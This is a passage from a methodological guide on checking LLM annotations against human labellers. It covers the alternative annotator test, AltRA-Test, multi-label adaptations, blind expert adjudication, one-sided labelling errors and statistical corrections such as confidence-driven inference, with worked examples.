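Suppose the model's average Jaccard similarity with the humans is really 0.10 lower than the humans' similarity with each other, and the differences vary from message to message as much as in the chat example. A standard 5% test would miss this shortfall about 72% of the time with 20 messages, 42% with 50 and 1% with 200. If a non-significant result counts as approval, labelling fewer messages makes a poor model more likely to be approved.

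A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the model is worse than a human by at least the non-inferiority margin. The model passes if the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit for the difference (model minus human) is above minus the margin. With a margin of 0.10, a model that is truly 0.10 worse passes only about 5% of the time, however many messages there are. Small studies are therefore more likely to fail good models than to pass bad ones. On the eight chat messages, the difference is 0 but the lower limit is about −0.19, so the model fails.

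An equivalence test also sets an upper limit on agreement, so a model that agrees with the humans much more than they agree with each other fails as well. The upper limit makes sense when a study is about how people differ, but there is usually no reason to reject a model for agreeing too well when the aim is to save human labour.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues proposed a non-inferiority test that compares the model with each human separately. It works best with at least three humans, because with two, there is only one person left to serve as the reference. The steps are:

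1. Leave out one human at a time, as before, and score the model and that human against the others on every item.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the model scores at least as high as the human, and the share on which the human scores at least as high as the model. A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether the model's share is greater than the human's share minus a margin, ε.
4. Correct the p-values for multiple testing, since there is one for each human.
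5. Calculate the winning rate, which is the proportion of humans the model beat. The model passes if this is at least 0.5.

The margin lets a model count as beating a human annotator even when it does slightly worse, because the model is cheaper and faster. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.20 when the humans are experts, 0.15 for trained annotators such as students, and 0.10 for crowd workers.

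Step 4 corrects the p-values with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins to 5%. The procedure allows for tests that depend on one another, as these do because each human is part of the reference for the others. With three humans, the model beats all three if every p-value is at most 0.027. Otherwise, it beats two if the two smallest are at most 0.018, or one if the smallest is at most 0.009.

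The winning rate is a coarse way to compare models, since with three humans it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Calderon and colleagues instead recommend comparing models by the average advantage probability, which is the average of a model's shares in step 2. It estimates how often the model does at least as well as a randomly chosen human.

### A worked example with a third human

Suppose a third person labels the eight chat messages:

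| Message | Human 1 | Human 2 | Human 3 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | F | F | F |
| 2 | W | W, A | W | W |
| 3 | A, E | A | A, E | A, E |
| 4 | C | C | C | C, F |
| 5 | F, A | F | F, A | A |
| 6 | E | A, E | A, E | A |
| 7 | W | W | W | W |
| 8 | F | C | C | F, C |

Jaccard similarity can serve as the score in step 1. With Human 1 set aside, the model's score on each message is its average Jaccard similarity with Humans 2 and 3, and Human 1's score is calculated in the same way:

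| Message | Model | Human 1 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Tie |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Tie |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1 | Human 1 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | Human 1 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0 | Model |

The model scores at least as high as Human 1 on six messages, and Human 1 scores at least as high as the model on seven. Repeating this for the other two humans, with a margin of 0.15, gives:

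| Human set aside | Model's share | Human's share | Human minus model | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | 0.750 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.46 |
| Human 2 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Human 3 | 0.625 | 1.000 | 0.375 | 0.87 |

The model beats none of the human annotators, so its winning rate is 0. The p-values only show how the calculation works, because Calderon and colleagues use a t-test only with at least 30 items. With fewer, they recommend a test that doesn't assume normality, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, and preferably collecting more items.

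If 400 messages gave the same shares, the result would depend on the margin. With ε = 0.15, the model would beat only Human 2 and fail the test. With ε = 0.20, it would also beat Human 1 and pass with a winning rate of 2/3.

The test counts how many messages the model wins, regardless of the margin. On message 5 the model trails Human 1 by 0.50, which counts the same as a loss by 0.01. A researcher who cares about the size of the errors should also report the difference in mean Jaccard, with a confidence interval from the paired bootstrap.

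Calderon and colleagues prove that, for single labels, an annotator who always gives the majority answer has an advantage probability of 1. The same is true for label sets scored with Jaccard similarity if the annotator always chooses the set with the highest total similarity to all the humans' sets. This total is at least as high as any human's, which includes a 1 for that human's similarity to themselves. Removing that human from the reference lowers their total by exactly 1 and the annotator's by at most 1, so the annotator still scores at least as high. The test therefore rewards closeness to the group's consensus, whether or not the consensus is right.

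### The Statistical Turing Test

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* turned its comparison of alphas, in which the model replaces one human at a time, into an equivalence test. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) explain in *ALTRA-TEST* that the researcher averages the alphas of the altered groups and uses a paired bootstrap to test whether this average is close enough to the humans' alpha, whether above or below it.

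For the chat messages, alpha with Jaccard distance is 0.69 for the three humans. It is 0.63 when the model replaces Human 1, 0.69 when it replaces Human 2 and 0.53 when it replaces Human 3. The average of these three scores is 0.62, about 0.07 lower than the agreement among the humans.

To set the margin, the researcher needs two separate groups of humans who have labelled the same items. The margin is the difference between the two groups' alphas, multiplied by a scaling factor. If the alphas were 0.75 and 0.65 and the factor were 0.5, the margin would be 0.05 and the model would fail. This method bases the margin on how much human groups actually differ. However, it needs at least four annotators, and the margin is zero if the two groups have equal alphas. The original paper also gives several values for the factor without recommending one.

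Equivalence tests also need more data. Omar and colleagues simulated an equivalence version of their own test, and a model exactly as accurate as the humans passed only 36% of the time with 200 items and 52% with 300.

### AltRA-Test

In both of these tests, the same people have to label many of the same items. Crowd workers often label only a few items each, and many published datasets do not record who gave which label. Of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues collected, 11 did not meet the requirements of the earlier tests. Their AltRA-Test needs only three human labels for each item, from anyone:

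1. Draw a bootstrap sample of items.
2. For each item drawn, pick three of its human labels at random.
3. Copy each trio and replace one of its labels, chosen at random, with the model's.
4. Calculate alpha for the human trios and for the mixed trios.
5. Subtract the human alpha from the mixed alpha and add the margin, which is 10% of the humans' disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − human alpha).
6. Repeat several hundred times. The model passes if the 5th percentile of the results is above zero.

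The margin is wider for tasks on which the humans agree less. If their alpha is 0.80, replacing one label in three is allowed to lower it by at most 0.02. At an alpha of 0.40, the limit is 0.06. The margin shrinks in proportion for larger panels, because one replaced label has less effect.

Two of the three pairs in a mixed trio include the model, so if the model disagrees with the humans 15% more than they disagree with each other, the trio's average disagreement rises by two-thirds of that, which is the 10% limit. So, when the model and the humans use each label about equally often, the model passes only if its disagreement with a human is at most about 15% higher than the humans' disagreement with each other.

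In the chat example, the three humans have a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.75 with each other, so their disagreement is 0.25. The model's disagreement may then be at most about 0.29. It is 0.33, so the model would fail however many messages with the same pattern were tested. It could, however, pass the alternative annotator test with 400 messages and a margin of 0.20.

### Evidence for AltRA-Test

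Omar and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data. Every item had one right label out of four, and the humans and the model each gave either that label or a random one. The probability of a random label ranged from 10% to 50% and was set separately for the humans and the model. With 200 items, models less error-prone than the humans passed 98% of the time, and more error-prone models passed about 1% of the time. With 100 items, the better models still passed 88% of the time. The method approved more good models than the two earlier tests did at the same rate of false approvals, especially on small samples.

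These results are encouraging, but Omar and colleagues chose the 10% margin using the same simulations, though the margin also worked when they changed how the labels were distributed. The 98% covers only models that were clearly better than the humans, not those that were equally good. The method was weaker with only two possible labels, where better models passed 82% of the time with 200 items. This matters for anyone testing each label in a codebook separately.

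They then ran the test on real data, using 18 models and 300 items from each of the 20 datasets, which covered text, images, audio and video. Not every model can handle every kind of input, so there were 201 combinations of model and dataset. With a standard prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, 71 of these (35%) passed. Choosing the best of up to five prompting methods for each model raised this to 95 (47%), but some of the increase is probably luck, because the researchers chose the prompts using the same items they tested on.

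The task usually mattered more than the model. Every model passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews, and none passed on judging how lonely a writer was. On loneliness, the humans had an alpha of 0.90, and replacing one label in three with Gemini 3.1 Pro's lowered it to 0.57. In 49 of the 71 passes, the model raised the group's agreement rather than just keeping it within the margin.

The researchers checked the test against known answers using CIFAR-10H, a dataset of photographs labelled by many people. They tried 45 combinations of model and prompt. Nine were at least as accurate as the average human (94%), and eight of those passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But all eight that passed used one of three versions of Gemini, since no other model came close to the required agreement. This is good evidence that the test rejects inaccurate models on a clear task,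 but weaker evidence about which good models it accepts.

About 100 items are often enough for the test. Models that passed with 300 items usually needed between 70 and 150 to pass, with a median of 111. These figures exclude models that failed with 300 items, so they do not show how often such a model would pass by luck with 100.

Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when the humans' alpha is below 0.2. The test's margin grows as the humans disagree more, so a model can pass without reading the items. In their simulations, a model that answered at random never passed when the humans' alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2, but it passed 6–12% of the time between 0.05 and 0.1, and 62–92% of the time below 0.05. Five of their real datasets had an alpha below 0.2. On one of them, ratings of synthetic speech, the humans' alpha was 0.05 and all seven models passed with their best prompts.

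AltRA-Test and the alternative annotator test often disagree, although some of the same researchers designed both. On the 94 combinations where both could run, 44 models passed AltRA-Test and 42 passed the alternative annotator test, but the two results matched in only 68 cases. Cohen's kappa between the tests is 0.44. On irony detection, nine models passed AltRA-Test and none passed the other test. Researchers should choose the test, like the metric, before seeing the results.

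### Using the tests with several labels per item

Neither study uses a real dataset in which annotators can give an item several labels, so a researcher with a multi-label codebook has to adapt the tests. For the alternative annotator test, the natural choice is to use Jaccard similarity as the score, as in the worked example. Calderon and colleagues allow any similarity measure and used one for free-text descriptions of shapes.

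For AltRA-Test, the researcher can calculate alpha with Jaccard or MASI distance. Omar and colleagues prove that, as the number of items grows, the test approves models outside the margin at most 5% of the time. The proof covers any distance that is bounded, symmetric and zero for identical answers, provided the number of possible answers is finite. Five labels allow 32 sets, so Jaccard distance qualifies if two blank answers have a distance of 0.

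| Adaptation | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Alternative annotator test with Jaccard | The test works with other similarity scores, but neither study tried label sets |
| Alternative annotator test on separate yes/no cells | Calderon and colleagues tried it on 22 questions about climate articles |
| AltRA-Test with Jaccard or MASI distance | The proof covers it for large samples |
| AltRA-Test's 10% margin, 0.2 limit and 100 items, for label sets | No direct evidence, because all the experiments used single labels |

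A researcher could choose the margin by simulating label sets with known right answers, with each codebook category as common as it is in their own data, and finding the value at which models worse than the human annotators pass less than 5% of the time.

Testing each yes/no cell separately can approve a useless annotator. On Liu and colleagues' 72 codes, an annotator who left everything blank would match a human on about 97% of the cells. The human's share of wins could therefore exceed the blank annotator's by at most about 0.03, far below the smallest suggested margin of 0.10, so the blank annotator would pass with enough cells. If the test used Jaccard on whole messages instead, the blank annotator would score 0 on every message that the other humans labelled.

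Calderon and colleagues found a similar problem in ratings of whether a summary was consistent with the original text. Human raters gave the top score 89% of the time, so a model that always gave it would tie on most items and pass. To correct for this, Calderon and colleagues weight each item by the inverse of how common its majority label is. This works for a single yes/no label, but label sets often have no majority answer to base the weights on.

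Testing each label separately also multiplies the number of tests. Five labels and three humans produce 15 p-values. For a model tested in several domains, Calderon and colleagues advise correcting for all the p-values together. Applying the same correction to these 15 would require a p-value of about 0.001 for a single win to count.

Yes/no labels also make disputed items uninformative when three humans label each item. If the two humans used as the reference disagree, any answer matches exactly one of them, so the model and the excluded human always tie. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, used the test to validate GPT-5-mini on two binary choices, including whether a cluster of a language model's internal states is broad or narrow in theme. With three humans, only the clusters on which the other two agreed could count for or against the model.

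### What the researcher has to decide

The result often depends on the margin. When Calderon and colleagues varied it, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset with a margin above 0.30, and nearly every model failed with a margin below 0.05. The margins they recommend, 0.10 to 0.20, are rules of thumb and lie in the range where results change. They accept any value that the researcher can justify, for example by what human labels cost and how serious mistakes would be.

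The advice to give experts a larger margin is debatable. Experts cost more, so replacing them with a model saves more money, but researchers often hire experts because mistakes have serious consequences, which would be a reason for a smaller margin. AltRA-Test's margin shrinks when the humans agree closely, as good experts usually do, so it tends to be smaller for them.

The threshold for the winning rate is also a choice. At a threshold of 0.5, the model must beat at least two of three human annotators, or two of four. Calderon and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold when the stakes are high.

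Both tests compare the model with the humans who took part, so weak annotators make them easier to pass. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the humans agree with each other, and to use a smaller margin and more items when that agreement is low. If only one expert is available, they suggest recruiting annotators with less expertise and testing whether the model or these recruits come closer to the expert's labels. But the model can then pass simply because the recruits were poor annotators.

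When annotators are divided, averaging can hide the minority's view. Omar and colleagues simulated a larger and a smaller group of annotators with different right answers. A model that followed the larger group passed at high rates, while one that followed the smaller group, even accurately, rarely passed when that group was much smaller.

A milder version of this appeared in real data, where 123 people had judged the safety of chatbot conversations. Four models passed when the test used all the annotators, but only Gemma-3-12B passed separately in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three narrowly failed among Latinx annotators, and one of them also failed in two other groups. Narrow failures are likely when a model has to pass 13 tests, so this is only weak evidence that the models misjudge one group. It does show that a model can pass overall without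 passing in every group.

### A published validation with 74 and 72 items

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, studied how language models answer questions that contain a false assumption. They used Gemini 3 Flash to rate the answers and validated it with the alternative annotator test. Three graduate students rated 74 answers to ordinary questions and 72 answers to questions with a false assumption, and the margin was 0.15. The model beat all three students on both sets:

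| Student | Ordinary questions: student's share | Ordinary questions: model's share | False assumptions: student's share | False assumptions: model's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.851 | 0.932 | 0.833 | 0.861 |
| 2 | 0.838 | 0.892 | 0.403 | 0.917 |
| 3 | 0.892 | 0.892 | 0.833 | 0.917 |

On ordinary questions, the model and Student 3 have the same share, 0.892, or 66 of the 74 answers. They tied on 58 answers and each lost on eight, so the model counts as the winner only because of the margin. The many ties probably arose because most answers to ordinary questions deserved the top rating, and in that case a model that always gives the top rating could also do well.

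The published shares are enough to repeat the test with other margins. The table shows how many of the three students the model beats:

| Margin | Ordinary questions | False assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

The model still passes on both sets with a margin of 0.10, so the conclusion is fairly robust. With a margin of 0.05 it fails on ordinary questions, and with no margin it fails on both sets. The study therefore supports the claim that the model is a reasonable substitute for one of these students, but not that it is better than them.

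A much smaller sample would have made the result depend even more on the margin. If there had been only 30 ordinary questions and the model had again tied exactly with Student 3, a margin of 0.15 would have given a p-value of about 0.05, too high for a win after the correction. A margin of 0.20 would have given about 0.014, low enough for a win if the model also beat another student.

On the false assumptions, Student 2 did at least as well as the model on only 40% of the answers, so the model could beat them easily. Their ratings also formed half of the reference for the other two students, which makes those comparisons noisier. As with the outlying evaluator in *Relevance similarity*, a researcher cannot tell from the scores alone why this student differs, and should read the disputed answers before relying on the test.

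## When agreement and label quality come apart

A model that passes these tests labels texts much as people do, but people can all make the same mistake. To decide whose labels are better, a judge has to compare them without knowing who produced them. Liu and colleagues ran this kind of blind comparison for their 72-label codebook of teachers' messages to an AI platform, and the result did not match their agreement scores.

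### Low agreement, equal preference

Three people with backgrounds in education labelled the messages after three rounds of practice, in which they discussed difficult cases and recorded their decisions. Five models then labelled the same messages using the definitions these people had written. The mean Jaccard similarity between the humans was 0.52, on the roughly 285 messages that all three labelled. Between the models and the humans it was 0.30, over 2,210 messages. Although the two figures come from different sets of messages, the models disagreed with the humans about 46% more than the humans disagreed with each other, and the limit in AltRA-Test is only about 15%.

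Liu and colleagues then recruited an expert with a doctorate in education and school teaching experience, who had taken no part in the labelling. The expert saw 855 pairs of label sets, each pair for the same message, in random order and without their sources. For each pair, the expert could prefer one set, call both adequate or call neither adequate. In 555 of the pairs, one set came from a human and the other from a model. The expert preferred the human's set in 265 of these and the model's in 250. The humans' share of these 515 preferences was 51.5% (95% interval 47.0% to 55.9%), so any overall preference was small.

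The even split hides large differences between the models:

| Model | Mean Jaccard with the humans | Comparisons won against humans | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.32 | 58.8% of 102 | 49% to 69% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.34 | 57.8% of 102 | 48% to 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | 49.1% of 106 | 39% to 59% |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 39.8% of 103 | 30% to 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.28 | 37.3% of 102 | 28% to 47% |

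The models' 48.5% share therefore depends on which models took part. It would have been 55% without GPT-4o and Haiku, and 39% with only those two. The differences also show that the expert was not choosing at random, since a spread this wide would occur in fewer than 1 in 200 studies if all five models were equally good.

Liu and colleagues also fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which scores each annotator so that the difference between two scores predicts how often one beats the other. Opus scored 0.351, the best human 0.288 and GPT-4o −0.524. These scores imply that the expert would prefer Opus to the best human 52% of the time and Opus to GPT-4o 71% of the time, so on this task the choice between the two models mattered more than the choice between Opus and the best human.

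### The labels behind the split

When a label appeared in only one of the two sets, Liu and colleagues recorded whether the expert preferred the set that included it. The table shows how often that happened, depending on who had assigned the label:

| Label | Assigned by a model | Assigned by a human |
|---|---|---|
| Unit planning | 79% | 0% (three cases) |
| Inquiry and deep questions | 65% | 23% |
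| Research and source analysis | 62% | 33% |
| English language arts skills | 61% | 30% |
| Entire lesson planning | 56% | 32% |
| Special education | 64% | 64% |
| Multimedia use for instruction | 35% | 71% |
| Tiered scaffolding | 27% | 86% |
| Generate summative assessments | 21% | 75% |

The humans agreed with each other fairly well on unit planning (Jaccard 0.56), entire lesson planning (0.50) and English language arts (0.48), but the expert thought they used these labels too sparingly. The humans may have settled on a narrow reading of them during their practice rounds, and measuring their agreement with each other could not reveal this.

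The models had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.15 with the humans on "inquiry and deep questions", but the expert usually agreed with the models, which had applied the label where the humans had not. Low agreement can therefore mean that the humans missed cases that the models labelled correctly.

The models did worst on labels that depend on a teacher's unstated purpose. For example, they often assigned tiered scaffolding, which means giving pupils different levels of support, to messages where the expert saw no such intention. Overall, Liu and colleagues found that the expert favoured the models on 12 labels, and they think 15 still need a human.

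These results for single labels are much less certain than the overall split because the median label had only 18 contested comparisons. A label that the expert endorsed in 11 of 18 cases (61%) would have an interval from about 39% to 80%, and among dozens of labels a few will have lopsided results by chance. The expert also judged whole sets of labels, so some labels may have been endorsed because of the others in their set.

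The study used one codebook and one expert, and a different expert might have shared the humans' narrower reading of lesson planning. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude only that agreement and expert judgement can diverge, not that the humans were systematically wrong.

### Why human agreement is still the default check

Other studies have asked experts to settle disagreements between people and models, with mixed results. For *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), three psychology experts reviewed 101 texts on which a model and the existing labels disagreed about unhelpful patterns of thinking. They did not know which label was which, and they split almost evenly between the two. In *Enhancing Detection of Message Intents in a Mobile Health Smoking-Cessation Intervention*, an expert reviewed disagreements in the test data and found the model wrong in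 55%, the humans wrong in 39% and both wrong in 6%. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, an expert read both sides' reasons for 85 disagreements and sided with the humans in 47%, with GPT-5-mini in 31% and with neither in 22%.

Experts judged that between about 30% and 50% of the apparent model errors were not errors. But the humans did at least as well as the models in all three studies, so a researcher who knows nothing else about a task has no good reason to assume that the model is right when it disagrees with a human labeller.

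Agreement was also useful in Liu and colleagues' own study. The three models with the highest Jaccard similarity to the humans were the three the expert liked best, and the two with the lowest did worst. A researcher who had used agreement only to choose a model would have avoided the poor ones.

Disagreement between a model and human annotators is most informative on texts that people find clear. Nakamura and colleagues set aside one human at a time and checked whether the other two agreed. In the seven studies with higher human agreement, the models matched the third human on 89% of the texts where the other two agreed, and on 66% of the texts where they split. Much of the disagreement between models and people therefore comes from texts that people also disagree on. When independent annotators all agree on a label and the model gives a different one, the model is more likely to be wrong,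 unless the annotators share a rule that is missing from the codebook.

Agreement between models is weak evidence of label quality, because models tend to make the same choices. The five models in the teacher study had Jaccard similarities of 0.37 to 0.68 with each other, yet the humans had assigned only 63% of the labels that all five models assigned. A blind expert review is better evidence, but it costs more, and the expert's own judgement may be unusual.

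### Errors that run in one direction

Even if the human labels are correct, a high agreement score can hide errors that distort the results. Suppose that people and a model label 1,000 chat messages with the five-label codebook, and that the people are always right:

| Label | Humans assigned | Model assigned | Shared | Model missed | Model added | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F (facts) | 400 | 400 | 355 | 45 | 45 | 0.89 |
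| W (writing) | 300 | 300 | 285 | 15 | 15 | 0.95 |
| A (advice) | 200 | 120 | 115 | 85 | 5 | 0.72 |
| E (emotion) | 100 | 100 | 85 | 15 | 15 | 0.85 |
| C (code) | 150 | 150 | 140 | 10 | 10 | 0.93 |
| **Total** | **1,150** | **1,070** | **980** | **170** | **90** | |

The model's Micro-F1 is 1,960/2,220 = 0.88, which most researchers would accept. The model makes 90 errors on F and 90 on A. On F, the missed and added labels cancel out, so the model gets the share of factual questions right, at 40%. On A, it misses 85 messages and adds only five, so its labels put the share of messages asking for advice at 12%, when the true figure is 20%.

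Labelling more messages would not correct the model's figure. With 100,000 messages, its 95% interval would run from 11.8% to 12.2% and still exclude the true value.

The errors do more damage if they differ between groups the researcher wants to compare. Suppose half of the messages came from phones and half from computers, and 100 of the 500 in each group ask for advice. Phone users tend to leave the request unstated, so the model misses 75 of their requests but only 10 from computer users. If the five added labels are all on phone messages, the model labels 6% of phone messages and 18% of computer messages as asking for advice. A significance test would find strong evidence of a difference, although the true rate is 20% in both groups.

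Errors unrelated to the groups usually do less harm. They make real differences look smaller, so the researcher is more likely to miss a difference than to find a false one. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) draws the same distinction for regressions: small, random errors mainly weaken the estimated relationships and are easy to correct, while systematic errors give wrong estimates no matter how large the sample is.

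### From labels to wrong conclusions

Baumann and colleagues, whose best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, collected over 13 million labels on texts from 21 datasets. For each hypothesis, they divided the texts into two groups and tested whether a label was more common in one of them, first with human labels and then with a model's. The model's labels could lead to four kinds of error:

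- Type I: a significant difference where the human labels show none
- Type II: no significant difference where the human labels show one
- Type S: a significant difference in the opposite direction
- Type M: a difference in the right direction but of the wrong size

| Source of labels | Overall | Type I | Type II | Type S | Type M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% | 41% |
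| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% | 42% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% | 77% |
| Random labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% | – |

The overall rate gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels, and leaves out Type M error. The Type M column shows the average error in the size of the difference, relative to its size in the human labels.

Baumann and colleagues found that LLMs from 2024 and 2025 could lead to wrong conclusions even when they labelled accurately. On one task, a model and prompt with a weighted F1 of 0.93 led to the wrong conclusion for half of the hypotheses. Passing the alternative annotator test did not guarantee correct conclusions either.

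Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. A change from p = 0.04 to p = 0.06 counts as an error, and error rates came close to 70% for results near the 0.05 threshold. The human-based result is also an estimate from a sample. But errors remained common well away from the threshold, so borderline cases explain only part of the problem.

Baumann and colleagues report no relationship between human agreement and the risk of a wrong conclusion. Their evidence is limited because they had removed the texts on which the human annotators disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha was therefore exactly 1 for most of the tasks where they could calculate it, so there was little variation in agreement to study.

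Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2025), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, give a clearer example of how LLM labels can agree relatively well with human labels and still lead to a different conclusion. They studied 2,300 news headlines about global warming, and asked whether headlines with words like "expert" or "proven" were more likely to treat it as a serious concern. These headlines were less likely to do so according to the human labels, but more likely according to GPT-4o's, even though GPT-4o agreed with the humans more on this task (a kappa of 0.57) than on the other two in the study.

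### Checking the direction of the errors

A researcher can look for one-sided errors with the validation sample already in hand:

1. For each label, count the items where only the humans assigned it and the items where only the model did.
2. Compare the two counts. If errors were equally likely in both directions, the counts would be similar.
3. Repeat the comparison within every group that the analysis will compare, such as phone and computer users.
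4. Read the items behind any lopsided count, and revise the codebook or prompt if they have something in common.

In a random sample of 200 chat messages from the example, the researcher would expect the model to miss about 17 requests for advice and wrongly label one other message as a request. If the two errors were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur in about one in 7,000 samples. A sample of 200 is therefore plenty to detect this bias, although it is too small to estimate kappa precisely. Smaller biases and rarer labels need more items.

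Counting cannot show who is right, since the humans may be the ones who overlook a label.

### Adjudicating disagreements blind

An adjudicator can settle that question by reading the disputed items. The review is only fair if it treats both sides alike:

1. Draw disagreements at random, with known probabilities, and include enough for each label that matters.
2. Add some items on which the humans and the model agree, because both may have made the same mistake.
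3. Hide the sources and randomise the order, since people who see a model's suggestions tend to adopt them.
4. Choose an adjudicator who did not label the items or write the prompt.
5. Ask about one label at a time, and allow "both readings are defensible" and "neither is right" as answers.
6. Have a second adjudicator judge some of the same items, to check whether the verdicts depend on the person.

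Steps 2 and 5 go beyond what Liu and colleagues did. Judging one label at a time would prevent a label from being preferred because of the labels that accompany it, and would collect more evidence about each label from the same number of messages.

In the smoking-cessation study, the model and the humans disagreed on 15% of the test data, so a researcher who trusted the human labels would put the model's error rate at 15%. The expert found the model wrong in 61% of those cases, including those where both were wrong, which lowers its estimated error rate to about 9%. The humans' error rate was about 7%. Both estimates leave out cases where the model and the humans gave the same wrong label, because the expert reviewed only disagreements.

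### Combining a small human sample with the model's labels

A researcher who needs a prevalence or a comparison between groups can measure the model's errors on a random sample and correct for them, without having to eliminate them. Suppose the model assigns A to 13% of 100,000 messages. People label a random 1,000 of these, and the table above shows that the model missed 85 requests for advice and added five. The model's figure is therefore too low by (85 − 5)/1,000 = 8 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 13% + 8% = 21%.

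The margin of error is about 1.8 points, compared with 2.5 points if the researcher used only the 1,000 human labels. Reaching 1.8 points with human labels alone would take about 1,900 of them. The better the model, the fewer human labels the researcher needs, but the estimate has no systematic bias even if the model is poor.

The same correction works for comparisons. In the phone and computer example, the researcher would add 14 points to the phone users' 6% and 2 points to the computer users' 18%. Both come to 20%, which removes the false difference. For a multi-label question, such as how many messages both ask for advice and express emotion, the researcher should define the combination as a new yes/no label and correct it directly, because the corrected figures for A and E are not enough to work out how often they occur together.

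Confidence-driven inference, the method that Gligorić and colleagues propose, improves on this by asking people to label the texts on which the model is most likely to be wrong:

1. The model labels every text and states how confident it is in each answer.
2. People label a first batch of texts.
3. The researcher uses this batch to train a small model that predicts the LLM's errors from its confidence.
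4. People label more texts, chosen at random but with a higher probability where the predicted error is larger. The researcher retrains the error model from time to time.
5. The researcher combines all the labels, weighting the human corrections as in a stratified sample.

For the prevalence of a label over *n* texts, the estimate is

θ = (1/n) Σ [λM + (H − λM) × ξ/π]

where M is the model's label for a text (0 or 1), H is the human label, ξ is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability of choosing it.

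The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the model. The researcher calculates the value that minimises the estimate's error. With λ = 0, the formula ignores the model, so in large samples a bad model cannot make the estimate worse than one from the human labels alone.

Gligorić and colleagues tested the method with 500 human labels on five quantities. The gain is the increase in the effective number of human labels, so a gain of 30% makes 500 labels as useful as 650. The last column shows how often a 90% interval computed from GPT-4o's labels alone contained the value from the full set of human labels:

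| Quantity | Gain, confidence-driven | Gain, uniform sampling with λ = 1 | Coverage, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging words on politeness | 30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of words like "we" on politeness | 319% | −8% | 69% |
| Headlines about global warming | 103% | 14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning news articles | 30% | 21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning news articles | 64% | 61% | 90% |

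The confidence-driven intervals contained the right value 91% to 97% of the time. The negative gains in the third column show that a simple correction with an unreliable model can be worse than using no model.

Baumann and colleagues judged these methods less favourably. Mixing human and model labels without correction left Type I error rates of at least 30%, and confidence-driven inference reduced them to the usual 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But its combined rate of Type II errors (missed differences) and Type S errors (differences with the wrong sign) was up to 60 percentage points higher than that of the uncorrected mix. Using human labels alone worked best on average in their tests, and 1,000 of them reduced the overall error rate to about 20%. The guarantee that adding model labels won't make estimates worse holds only for large samples, which may explain part of the difference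 between the two studies. For a small study testing a new claim, a random sample of human labels is simpler and safer. The corrections are most useful for estimating frequencies in large collections.

The Python package *ppi_py* and the R package *dsl*, both listed in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), implement two closely related corrections and make the calculations easy. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* suggests having experts label 5–10% of the texts, but precision depends on the number of human labels, not their share of the collection. Five percent of 1,000 texts is only 50, which is rarely enough.

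All these corrections treat the human labels as correct, so they would reproduce the narrow reading of lesson planning in the teacher study. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) describes a method that includes expert adjudication. The model labels everything, two people label a random sample, and an expert adjudicates a random part of that sample, with a higher probability where the two people disagree. The method uses the expert's verdicts to correct the human labels, then uses the corrected human labels to correct the model. In simulations, the error of the final estimate was 10–17% lower than with the expert's labels alone, provided that the ordinary human labels contained useful information. Cases on which the two people agree must still have some chance of reaching the expert, because a stratified sample cannot leave out any group.

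### Validation without human labels

Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, proposes a check for cases where no reliable human labels exist. The model labels a text, then writes many new texts from that label. The label passes if the new texts are about as similar in meaning to the original as they are to one another. Two conditions have to hold first:

- When the model labels its own generated texts, it must recover the label that it started from.
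- Texts generated from different labels must be clearly different from each other.

Hansen tested the method on 200 sentences from financial news, in two samples of 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5's labels passed for 82% of the sentences on which the human annotators had all agreed and 68% of those on which they had often disagreed. The model's agreement with the human labels was 92% and 65%, respectively. Both rates were lower for the disputed sentences, but the pass rate fell by less. The test also showed the risk of using too fine a scale. With five levels of sentiment instead of three, the model recovered "mostly negative" from its own texts only 5–7% of the time.

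The method assumes that every text has one true label, that the label shapes the meaning of the whole text, and that the model can both write and recognise such texts. Hansen warns that a text with several applicable labels will probably fail, so the method is a poor fit for multi-label tasks. The method also fails for content that a model refuses to write, such as hate speech.

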